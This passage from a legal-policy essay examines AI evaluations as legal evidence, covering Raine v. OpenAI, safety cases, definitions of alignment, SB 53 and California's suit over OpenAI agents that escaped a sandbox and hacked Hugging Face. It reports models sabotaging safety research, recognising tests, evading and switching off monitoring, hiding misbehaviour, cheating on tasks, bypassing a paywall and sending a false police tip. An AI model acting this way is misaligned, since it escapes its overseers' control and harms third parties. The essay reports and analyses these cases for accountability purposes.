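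At that rate, 1,000 test runs would leave only 40 in which the model didn't say it suspected a test. Even if the model passed all 40, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 7%. The other 960 runs still have some value, because a model that suspects a test may behave just as it would otherwise. But someone has to show that it does, for instance by removing the clues that a scenario is a test and checking whether the behaviour changes. A model's silence about any suspicion is also weak evidence that it took the scenario for real.

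In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI lab, where they could sabotage safety research. They also measured whether the models could distinguish tests from real use, and whether they tended to do so. In further tests, the UK's AI Security Institute examined whether Anthropic models would continue sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. The institute advised caution in reading these results, because models are getting better at recognising evaluations and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

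After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by breaking the rules. These tests should catch a repeat of those incidents, but they offer less assurance about behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

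### Raine v. OpenAI

Several of these statistical points become legal arguments in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and killed himself on 11 April 2025. In their *First Amended Complaint* (2025), his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. They are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other claims.

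The Raines also attack how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model Adam used. They allege that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024 to beat an announcement by Google, and that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. They also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

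The Raines' most specific evidence about testing comes from the GPT-5 system card. They report that GPT-4o scored 100% in the "self-harm/instructions" category on OpenAI's standard test, which they say asks one harmful question at a time, but 73.5% in the same category on a newer test made up largely of multi-turn dialogues. They call the perfect scores an "illusion" and conclude that OpenAI had evaluated the model almost entirely on isolated prompts, although it had designed the product for long conversations.

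The Raines say that a proper evaluation would have tested the product the way people use it. It would have included long conversations, because the messages between Adam and ChatGPT eventually exceeded 650 a day. It would have allowed time to find conflicting instructions, such as one to refuse requests about self-harm and another to "assume best intentions" without asking users what they meant. It would also have considered the whole conversation. They say that OpenAI's moderation software rated the last photograph Adam uploaded as a 0% risk of self-harm, despite months of earlier messages that suggested he was at risk.

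### Reading the 100% and the 73.5%

The 26.5-point difference is striking, but it doesn't prove everything the Raines want it to, because it combines the effect of longer dialogues with the effect of more difficult requests. OpenAI states in the system card that it built the newer test to be harder and expected lower scores on it. To separate the two effects, a tester could put the same request at turn 1, turn 50 and turn 200 of otherwise similar conversations and have the same grader score each reply.

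A model can also score lower on longer dialogues even if its safeguards don't weaken. If graders fail a dialogue for a single unsafe reply, a model whose replies are each safe 99% of the time, independently of one another, would pass about 73% of 31-turn dialogues. The user is in danger whether or not the safeguards weaken, but the difference matters for the claim that OpenAI hid a flaw that made its safeguards deteriorate over time.

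The Raines describe the scores as success rates for "identifying" self-harm content, but OpenAI measured whether the model avoided producing an unsafe reply. A model could recognise a crisis and still answer badly, or miss it and happen to say nothing harmful. The test also deliberately concentrates on hard cases, so a score of 73.5% doesn't mean that about a quarter of real conversations about self-harm went wrong. OpenAI warned with its October 2025 results that the error rates don't represent average use.

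OpenAI also used the latest versions of its existing models for the comparison, so the 73.5% probably describes GPT-4o as it was in the summer of 2025 rather than the version Adam talked to. In late April, after his death, the company had begun to withdraw an update that made the model too flattering and had changed the model's standing instructions. The version he talked to might have scored better or worse.

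The system card also reports what OpenAI measured in August 2025, and does not establish which tests it had run before the launch 15 months earlier. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o describes red-teaming that included multi-turn conversations, but some of that work took place after the May launch and much of it concerned the voice feature. Internal records should settle the question, and the Raines' lawyers will presumably ask for them.

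Even after these corrections, the comparison damages any defence based on the perfect score. GPT-4o got everything right on the older test but failed often on another that OpenAI considered closer to real use. OpenAI had also called the older test "relatively saturated", meaning that recent models score so close to 100% that their results barely differ. A company could not fairly offer the perfect score to a jury as evidence that GPT-4o was safe in long conversations.

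The Raines also have a blog post that OpenAI published on 26 August 2025, the day they first sued. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become "less reliable in long interactions" and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. The post is better evidence about long conversations than the two scores, because it comes from the company and addresses length directly.

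### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In its November 2025 filing, the company argued that he had described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT (Stocktwits, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). By the company's count, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and reported in December that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed.

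Causation is probably OpenAI's strongest defense. Neither test score helps decide it, since both describe a model's average performance and the dispute is about one boy. The transcripts and his history matter much more. The 100 referrals are relevant because they show that the same software gave him better advice many times. But they can't settle the matter, because a test would count each referral as a pass, and a conversation with 100 passes and a few terrible failures would score highly. The Raines can also argue that every referral shows the software had detected the danger and continued the conversation anyway.

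OpenAI's other main defence is misuse. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes the company's argument that any harm resulted from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, and notes that OpenAI's terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm. In California, misuse generally defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Having a test category called "self-harm/instructions" therefore counts against OpenAI, whatever the score, because it shows that the company foresaw that some users would ask for such instructions. OpenAI could reply that it foresaw the danger, prohibited the conduct and built safeguards, and that a user who gets round them bears some of the responsibility. That argument might reduce the damages even if it doesn't defeat the claim.

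No court has decided what the GPT-4o tests establish. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), over Matthew Raine's opposition and with OpenAI's support. The order also paused all the cases, including challenges to the complaints, until a judge could take them over. The lawyers who asked for coordination had argued that the cases involve the same version of the same product. If so, a ruling on the tests could affect many families besides the Raines.

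Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told him to expect 50 or more, up from about two dozen, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). Swift also expected the litigation to last for years. In August, Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) identifies whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as the central question. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. If the court agreed, the families would have to rely mainly on negligence, and what OpenAI knew would matter more.

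### Test results as evidence of knowledge

The importance of a company's knowledge depends on the claim. The table describes California law, which governs the Raines' claims, in simplified form.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show about knowledge | How a bad test result helps |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design (strict liability) | Nothing | It shows how the product fails |
| Failure to warn (strict liability) | Experts knew of the risk or could have known | It shows that a test could find the risk |
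| Negligence | The company knew or should have known | It shows what the company knew |
| Punitive damages | Conscious disregard of safety, by clear and convincing evidence | It shows that the company went ahead anyway |

The classic example of plaintiffs using a company's own safety tests against it is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), about a boy badly burned when another car rear-ended a Ford Pinto and the Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. Ford's crash tests had shown that the tank was vulnerable at fairly low speeds, and the company knew of cheap improvements. A California appeals court relied on those tests in upholding $3.5 million in punitive damages. Without them, the plaintiffs would have had a much harder time proving that Ford consciously disregarded the danger.

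Plaintiffs' lawyers will probably look for the equivalent in AI cases. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that they will seek developers' safety evaluations and red-teaming records to prove knowledge. Courts can usually order a company to hand over such records even if it hasn't published them. Publication matters before that stage, because it lets people without access to the company's files write a detailed complaint. The Raines could include the 73.5% figure in theirs only because OpenAI had published it.

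This use of a test depends on dates. OpenAI published the 73.5% figure almost four months after Adam's death, so by itself it can't show what the company knew in April 2025. The Raines use the August blog post to argue that OpenAI must have learned about the weakness either in its hurried tests before launch or in the months that followed. This is a fair reason to demand the records, but the company could have learned most of it after April. Timing is less of an obstacle for the Lebanese family in the coordinated cases. Their 15-year-old son died in April 2026, when OpenAI's 2025 results had been public for months, but they would still need results for a model that he used.

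US courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because allowing this would punish people for making things safer. But California's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of this protection doesn't cover strict liability claims. Many courts also protect only the repair, not the investigation that led to it. A new evaluation looks more like an investigation than a repair, so courts may admit later test results at trial.

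### Whether this discourages testing

A company's lawyer might reasonably conclude from *Grimshaw* that not testing is the legally safest choice. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), by the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, uses a mathematical model to show that firms may investigate risks more if they can keep bad results to themselves. The effect appears under negligence but not under strict liability, because a strictly liable firm pays for the harm whether or not anyone knows what it knew. If that is right, treating chatbots as products rather than services would give companies less reason to avoid testing them.

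Courts have not been very sympathetic to the worry that disclosure discourages candid safety reviews. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), a shipping company made this argument when an injured seaman sought the minutes of its safety meetings. The federal appeals court in San Francisco ordered the company to hand them over. It reasoned that firms have plenty of other reasons to carry out routine safety reviews, including avoiding accidents and the lawsuits that follow.

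The other reply is that failing to test can itself be negligent. Rane's question about what a developer should have known already has a basis in American product law. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a leading asbestos case, the federal appeals court in New Orleans held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they have a duty to test their products. A company can therefore be liable for a danger it didn't find because it avoided looking.

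This removes only part of the incentive. A plaintiff who relies on a missing test has to prove that a careful company would have run it and that it would have revealed the danger, which is harder than presenting a bad test result. With AI, there is an unusual way to prove the second point, because an expert can run the missing test years later on the original model if the company has kept it along with its instructions and safeguards. A crashed car is rarely as easy to reconstruct. Early orders to preserve old versions could therefore help plaintiffs more than many of the documents they request.

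So far, the lawsuits don't seem to have stopped OpenAI from testing. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, it added tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, which is close to what the Raines say was missing. It has also continued to publish unflattering results. On a set of challenging prompts about self-harm, OpenAI reports scores of 83.6%, 93.6%, 88.4% and 87.8% for four successive Instant models. A plaintiff could quote the decline after the second model. OpenAI would answer that it ran these tests without the finished product's additional safeguards, so the scores may understate the product's safety. The lawsuits could still be affecting what employees write down or which results OpenAI publishes, but outsiders can't observe that.

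### Safety cases: putting the argument in writing

Readers of test scores have to work out for themselves why the results should mean the system is safe. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and railways have long had to write that reasoning down in a safety case. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two specialists in safety-critical computing, set out a demanding version in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). Its main parts are claims, arguments, evidence and "defeaters", their term for recorded doubts.

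A claim is a statement that can be true or false. The argument breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support directly. Here is a fragment of an invented case for a chatbot. Its main claim is that version 4 does not give users instructions for self-harm.

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| It gives none in single exchanges | No failures in 3,000 varied prompts | The prompts may miss teenagers' slang |
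| It gives none in conversations of up to 200 turns | Two failures in 500 simulated conversations | Simulated users may give up sooner than real ones |
| The automatic grader recognises such instructions | Clinicians agreed with it on 96% of 400 replies | All 400 replies were in English |
| Users get the version that the developer tested | The release log | Staff can change the chatbot's instructions between releases |

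Two of the long conversations failed, which contradicts the claim in the second row. With two failures in 500, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.3%. The developer has to either improve the model or change the claim to state how often failures occur and justify that rate as acceptable. It would not have faced this choice if it had reported "99.6%" in a system card.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measurement from the useful claim drawn from it. "The grader marked 3,000 replies as safe" is a measurement. Moving from that to the useful claim, "The chatbot doesn't give instructions for self-harm in single exchanges", needs its own justification. They also recommend asking how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. By this measure, GPT-4o's 100% on the standard test is weak evidence that it is safe in long conversations. A model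 that is safe in long conversations would probably get a perfect score on single prompts, but an unsafe model might too.

The doubts stay in the document. Whoever writes the case must either refute each doubt with further evidence or accept it openly as a remaining risk and explain why it is tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for an argument so thorough that no new information is likely to overturn it. Few AI developers could claim that today, because the behaviour that surprises them is often of a kind nobody had listed. Some do record part of what went wrong. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and explained why it did not consider them a significant safety concern.

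A safety case could help a court decide whether a developer had good reasons, at the time of release, to believe that its system was acceptably safe for the stated use. That is close to the question in a negligence claim, and even closer to what a regulator asks before approving a product. A dated document would also make it harder for either side to misrepresent those reasons later. But a safety case would do little to settle whether a particular conversation caused a death, and under strict liability a design can be defective even if the developer had good reasons to trust it.

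Recorded doubts carry the same legal risk as bad test results. If the chatbot in the table harmed a teenager who used slang, the plaintiff's lawyer would read the first row to the jury. The developer could best protect itself by showing what it did about the doubt before release. A jury is likely to be more forgiving of a company that found a problem, ran another test and explained the remaining risk than of one that only recorded the problem.

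In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence with the consultancy QinetiQ as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official Nimrod Review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was a "lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they merely documented what they already believed. When BAE Systems handed the work over, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

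He thought safety cases in general, not only the Nimrod's, had become long, bureaucratic documents that outside consultants wrote to satisfy a requirement and operators then didn't use. He wanted to keep them but call them "risk cases", to stop authors from starting with the conclusion that the system was safe. He also wanted them to be short, written in-house and easy for the people running the system to understand.

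AI developers could repeat most of these mistakes. A popular chatbot that has answered billions of questions invites the same confidence as an aircraft with 30 years of service, and a company about to launch a product has a strong incentive to start from the conclusion that it is safe. Frequent updates can also make a safety case out of date within weeks. A judge who receives one should therefore give less weight to its length than to signs that someone used it, such as a delayed release, a feature the developer removed, or a doubt that led to another test.

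## "Aligned" and "misaligned": from research terms to statutes and complaints

A safety case needs a main claim that evidence can support, and "the model is aligned" is rarely definite enough. Alignment is broadly the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend, but researchers use the word in at least four narrower senses. Legislators have mostly kept the word out of statutes, but it has reached the courts. In 2026 OpenAI described a break-in by its own software as "misaligned model activity", and California sued the company, based partly on what OpenAI had published about the problem.

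### Four senses of one word

The first sense concerns intent. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. Because this definition requires only trying, an aligned system can still make a terrible mistake through incompetence.

In the second sense, an aligned model follows a written specification. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution, both long documents about how their models should behave. An outsider can compare a model's replies with such a document more easily than with anyone's intentions. But unlike the VIPER chip's specification, these documents are written in ordinary language, so two careful readers may disagree about whether a reply complied.

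Other researchers call a model aligned if it has good values and would act well even where nobody has given it instructions. In launch announcements, "more aligned" often means only that a model did better than its predecessor on a set of alignment tests, which put models in situations that tempt them to deceive, cheat or sabotage. This last sense is backed by test scores, but those scores have the weaknesses of evaluations, including the tendency of recent models to recognise when someone is testing them.

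An invented example shows how the four differ. A bank offers its customers an AI assistant that can cancel subscriptions. The bank's specification requires the assistant to carry out customers' instructions promptly. It also forbids the assistant to infer anything about a customer's health from their payments, or to raise the subject, because customers had complained about intrusive remarks. A man of 70 asks the assistant to cancel every subscription whose emails he hasn't opened for six months. One is the automatic refill of his heart medicine. The assistant's log shows that it noticed the pharmacy's name, considered asking him about it, decided the rule forbade this, and cancelled the refill. He runs out of tablets and has to go to hospital.

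| Sense of "aligned" | Was the assistant aligned? |
|---|---|
| Tries to do what the user wants | No. It had reason to think he would object, and went ahead |
| Follows its specification | Yes |
| Has good values | Disputed |
| Scores well on alignment tests | Yes, if the tests contained nothing like this |

The third row is the difficult one. A decent human assistant would have asked the man about the pharmacy. However, some researchers want models to keep to their rules even when they judge an exception to be better, because a model that overrides its rules is hard to predict and correct. On that view, the assistant behaved well and the bank wrote a bad rule. The rule wasn't obviously bad, though, since it protected customers from a real annoyance.

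Considering the bank's intentions doesn't settle much. The bank wanted to protect its customers' privacy and wanted them to stay alive, but had not noticed that these aims could conflict.

### The nearest legal ideas

A court could decide the man's claim without choosing between these senses. In a design claim, the specification is part of the design, so following it is no defence. A confirmation question before every cancellation would have taken almost no effort to add and would not have revealed any guess about anyone's health.

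Some legal concepts resemble alignment. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every US state has adopted, a seller impliedly promises that goods are fit for a buyer's particular purpose if the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill. British consumers have a similar right for digital content they pay for. These rules are close to the first sense, but they cover only purposes the seller knew or should have known about. American courts disagree about when software counts as "goods".

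An agent's duties to the person they act for (the principal) look like an even better match. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, says an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and make reasonable efforts to pass on facts the principal would want to know. A human assistant who cancelled the refill without telling the principal would probably have broken the second duty.

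The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so the program can't owe anyone loyalty. The duty would have to fall on the bank, and a bank doesn't usually become a customer's agent for every purpose by offering an app. In addition, the assistant serves both the bank and the customer. A human agent in that position would normally have to disclose the conflict and get both principals to agree, but chatbot users seldom see the deploying company's instructions.

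The other senses of "aligned" have weaker legal counterparts. If a company promises that its model follows a published specification, a departure from it may break that promise or make the statement false. Courts rarely consider whether a defendant has good values, and more often consider what a reasonable person would have done. Test scores are evidence and have no legal standing of their own. When a company advertises an "aligned" model, the truth of the claim may therefore depend on which of the four meanings its customers had in mind.

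### What the statutes say instead

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act defines dangerous events by what a model does and how much harm follows, and it doesn't require models to be aligned.

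A "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three kinds of conduct:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
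- "evading the control" of the developer or user

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Two of the four kinds of incident come close to what researchers call misalignment. One is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The other is a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided that this happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior" and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. (The remaining two are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and tampering with or theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that leads to death or injury.)

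These definitions spare a court from deciding what a model's goals were, but they still leave a lot to judgment. The Act sets no probability at which a risk becomes "material", so a developer that puts the chance of a billion-dollar incident at one in 1,000 a year has to decide whether that counts. It is also unclear what makes oversight "meaningful". A person who approves 400 actions an hour is supervising the model in some sense, but the legislature might not consider that enough. And "deceptive" again raises the question of the model's mental state, unless a court is willing to ask only whether the output was likely to mislead the people monitoring the model.

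The bank's assistant would fall outside all of this, even though it was misaligned in at least one sense and put a man in hospital, because it harmed only one person and stayed within its controls. Conversely, a perfectly obedient model that helped a terrorist build a weapon would fall within the definition of catastrophic risk, even though it would be aligned with its user in Christiano's sense.

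SB 53 also prohibits developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead anyone about whether they are following it. The ban on misleading statements doesn't apply to a statement that was both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". If a developer's managers sincerely said that a test environment was sealed when nobody had ever checked, the statement would be in good faith but might not be reasonable. Only the attorney general can seek the Act's penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation.

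The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to a legal definition of misalignment. A reportable "safety incident" could include a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Without that risk condition, the definition would cover a great deal of harmless software, such as an assistant that corrects a typo without being asked. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that moved it much closer to California's law. The revised Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

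The EU has used the word more readily. A recital of the AI Act, part of the introductory text that helps courts interpret it, mentions problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, describes loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists misalignment with human intent or values among the possible causes. Developers of the most powerful models who sign the code agree to assess this risk, along with those from weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

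The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't specify whose intent or which values a model should be aligned with. Under the code, each signatory sets its own criteria for when a risk is acceptable and justifies them to the EU's AI Office. The term "misalignment" therefore identifies what developers should investigate, and a breach is more likely to depend on whether they did the assessment properly. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it must show by other means that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

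### A framework read two ways: GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 makes a developer's own framework enforceable, so a research term can acquire legal force if the developer uses it in that framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, for example, sorted dangerous capabilities into levels and listed safeguards for each. For a model with "High" capability in cybersecurity, it called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.

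On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and said it was the first model it had treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released it without the required misalignment safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, and the group argued that it had therefore violated SB 53.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only when High cyber capability accompanied "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, according to indirect tests and the judgment of OpenAI's experts. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was confident it had complied with SB 53.

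The framework's wording supports The Midas Project's reading. The requirement for cybersecurity mentioned no second condition, and OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release. OpenAI's reading does fit the requirement's purpose, because a model that can't pursue a plan for long has fewer ways to do serious damage by itself. An appendix to the framework gives this reading some support, since it lists lack of autonomy among the claims OpenAI might use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. Two other claims on the list are "value alignment" and "instruction alignment", so the framework itself distinguishes some of the four senses. But OpenAI would still have to show that the model lacked this autonomy, and it was relying on indirect tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led a prominent ranking of how long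 AI systems can work on tasks unaided.

There is no settled rule for reading such a document. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they tend to read laws that impose penalties in favour of the defendant. A framework backed by SB 53 has features of both a contract and a penal law. A strict reading would give other developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, while a lenient one would let companies explain what they had meant after they had already acted, so the duty to follow a published framework would do little to constrain them.

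Under either reading, the attorney general would only have to prove that the framework required safeguards that OpenAI did not have in place. A court would not have to find that GPT-5.3-Codex was misaligned. The attorney general's office told reporters that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In November it sued OpenAI over the company's safety practices, but that case concerned a different event.

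### The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI systems had escaped from a sandbox, a test environment meant to be isolated, and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said the system used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that hundreds of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) took part over about two and a half days. The agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI was testing with safeguards removed. OpenAI says it found out only days later, when Hugging Face told it. METR, an outside evaluator, also investigated.

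Bonta announced a formal investigation into OpenAI in August. At the end of September he served a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November and alleges that OpenAI answered his demands with little more than public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. He now accuses the company of putting growth first, but when it restructured in October 2025, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions ensuring that "safety will be prioritized".

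Officials describe the event differently. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, on behalf of 15 states, says OpenAI "released" an experimental model, while Bonta says it was testing one. The difference matters because most product law concerns things a company has supplied to somebody. SB 53 goes further and requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that circumvent oversight.

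It is uncertain whether the attack was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53. It was a cyberattack without human supervision, but nobody has reported a death, an injury or damage close to $1 billion, so Bonta would have to rely on the provision on deceiving the developer. He would have to show that the agents used deception against OpenAI, that the test was not designed to elicit it, and that the episode revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

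He relies instead on two broader laws cited on the complaint's title page, the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance provisions of California's Civil Code. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. A plaintiff can use the "unlawful" part to enforce other statutes. Under the "fraudulent" part, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that the company meant to deceive. The law has no equivalent of SB 53's good-faith exception, which may be part of why he chose it.

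Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already got out and were using other people's computing resources. Missing those signs would be enough to cast doubt on an assurance of constant oversight, but ignoring them would be a much more serious finding, and Bonta will need OpenAI's internal records to establish it.

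The second theory is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right shared by the public, such as a factory poisoning the air. One objection is that Hugging Face is a single company and can sue for itself. Bonta answers that anything connected to the internet could be next. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

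California courts have interpreted nuisance broadly before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies liable for lead paint inside private homes because they had promoted it decades earlier while knowing of the danger. Bonta's case is easier in one respect, because OpenAI was running the agents itself when they did the damage. But unlike the lead paint, which was already in the walls, much of the harm he describes hasn't happened yet, which makes his case harder.

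### The 80 incidents

Bonta alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which a reader could easily take to mean 80 attacks of that kind. The complaint describes some serious incidents, including unauthorised access to a foreign government database of health information and to critical systems at OpenAI itself. That doesn't mean most were serious, since an agent that opened a web page it wasn't supposed to reach might also count as a loss of control.

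"Loss of control" has no agreed threshold, and SB 53 uses the phrase without defining it. The statute counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. All 80 could therefore be losses of control in OpenAI's terms without any of them being a critical safety incident of that type.

The figure of 80 also comes without the total number of test runs. Eighty failures in 1,000 runs would be a rate of 8%, while 80 in ten million would be one in 125,000. OpenAI could fairly ask the court to consider the rate. The state could reply that even a low rate isn't reassuring when a single failure can involve hundreds of agents and another company's servers. It could add that 80 counts only the failures OpenAI knows about, and that OpenAI's monitoring didn't catch the biggest one.

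Misleading statements could lead to far larger penalties than the incidents themselves, because courts may count every communication as a separate violation. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If each of 80 incidents were one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he challenges, according to Boone.

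### OpenAI's research as evidence

Bonta rarely uses the word "misaligned" when he can describe conduct instead. He writes that the models "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and conceal their misbehaviour from monitors. Much of his supporting material comes from OpenAI. In California, a company's own statement can be evidence against it if the company authorised the speaker, and this rule clearly covers official reports and blog posts. Bonta also quotes a warning by current and former employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", which may be harder to get admitted as OpenAI's own statement.

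Each document's date limits what it can prove, as with the test scores in *Raine*. Bonta says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps show that it could have foreseen one in July. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents deployed inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and a research report a month later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both came too late to show what OpenAI knew in July. They are better evidence that the danger continues, which he needs to show to get a court order about the future.

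OpenAI's publications also help its defence, because it is harder to accuse a company of hiding a problem that it has repeatedly published papers about. The Ministry of Defence could have made a similar argument about VIPER, since its researchers had admitted in print that the proof was unfinished. But customers mostly read assurances and seldom read research reports, and a general warning that models may misbehave doesn't correct a specific claim that a sandbox will contain them.

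OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the state seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the big AI developers have found in their own models. He added that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment.

A separate case provides evidence for the first point. Four days before Bonta filed, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

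As a legal defence, the reply could help or hurt OpenAI. It suggests that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, which is relevant to whether its conduct was unfair. But a whole industry can be careless, as a court recognised in 1932 when it held a tugboat owner liable for not having a radio. And if every major lab knew that models sometimes act against instructions, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it couldn't have expected this from its own. Its better argument is that knowing about misalignment in general is different from foreseeing that hundreds of agents would escape a particular sandbox and attack a particular company.

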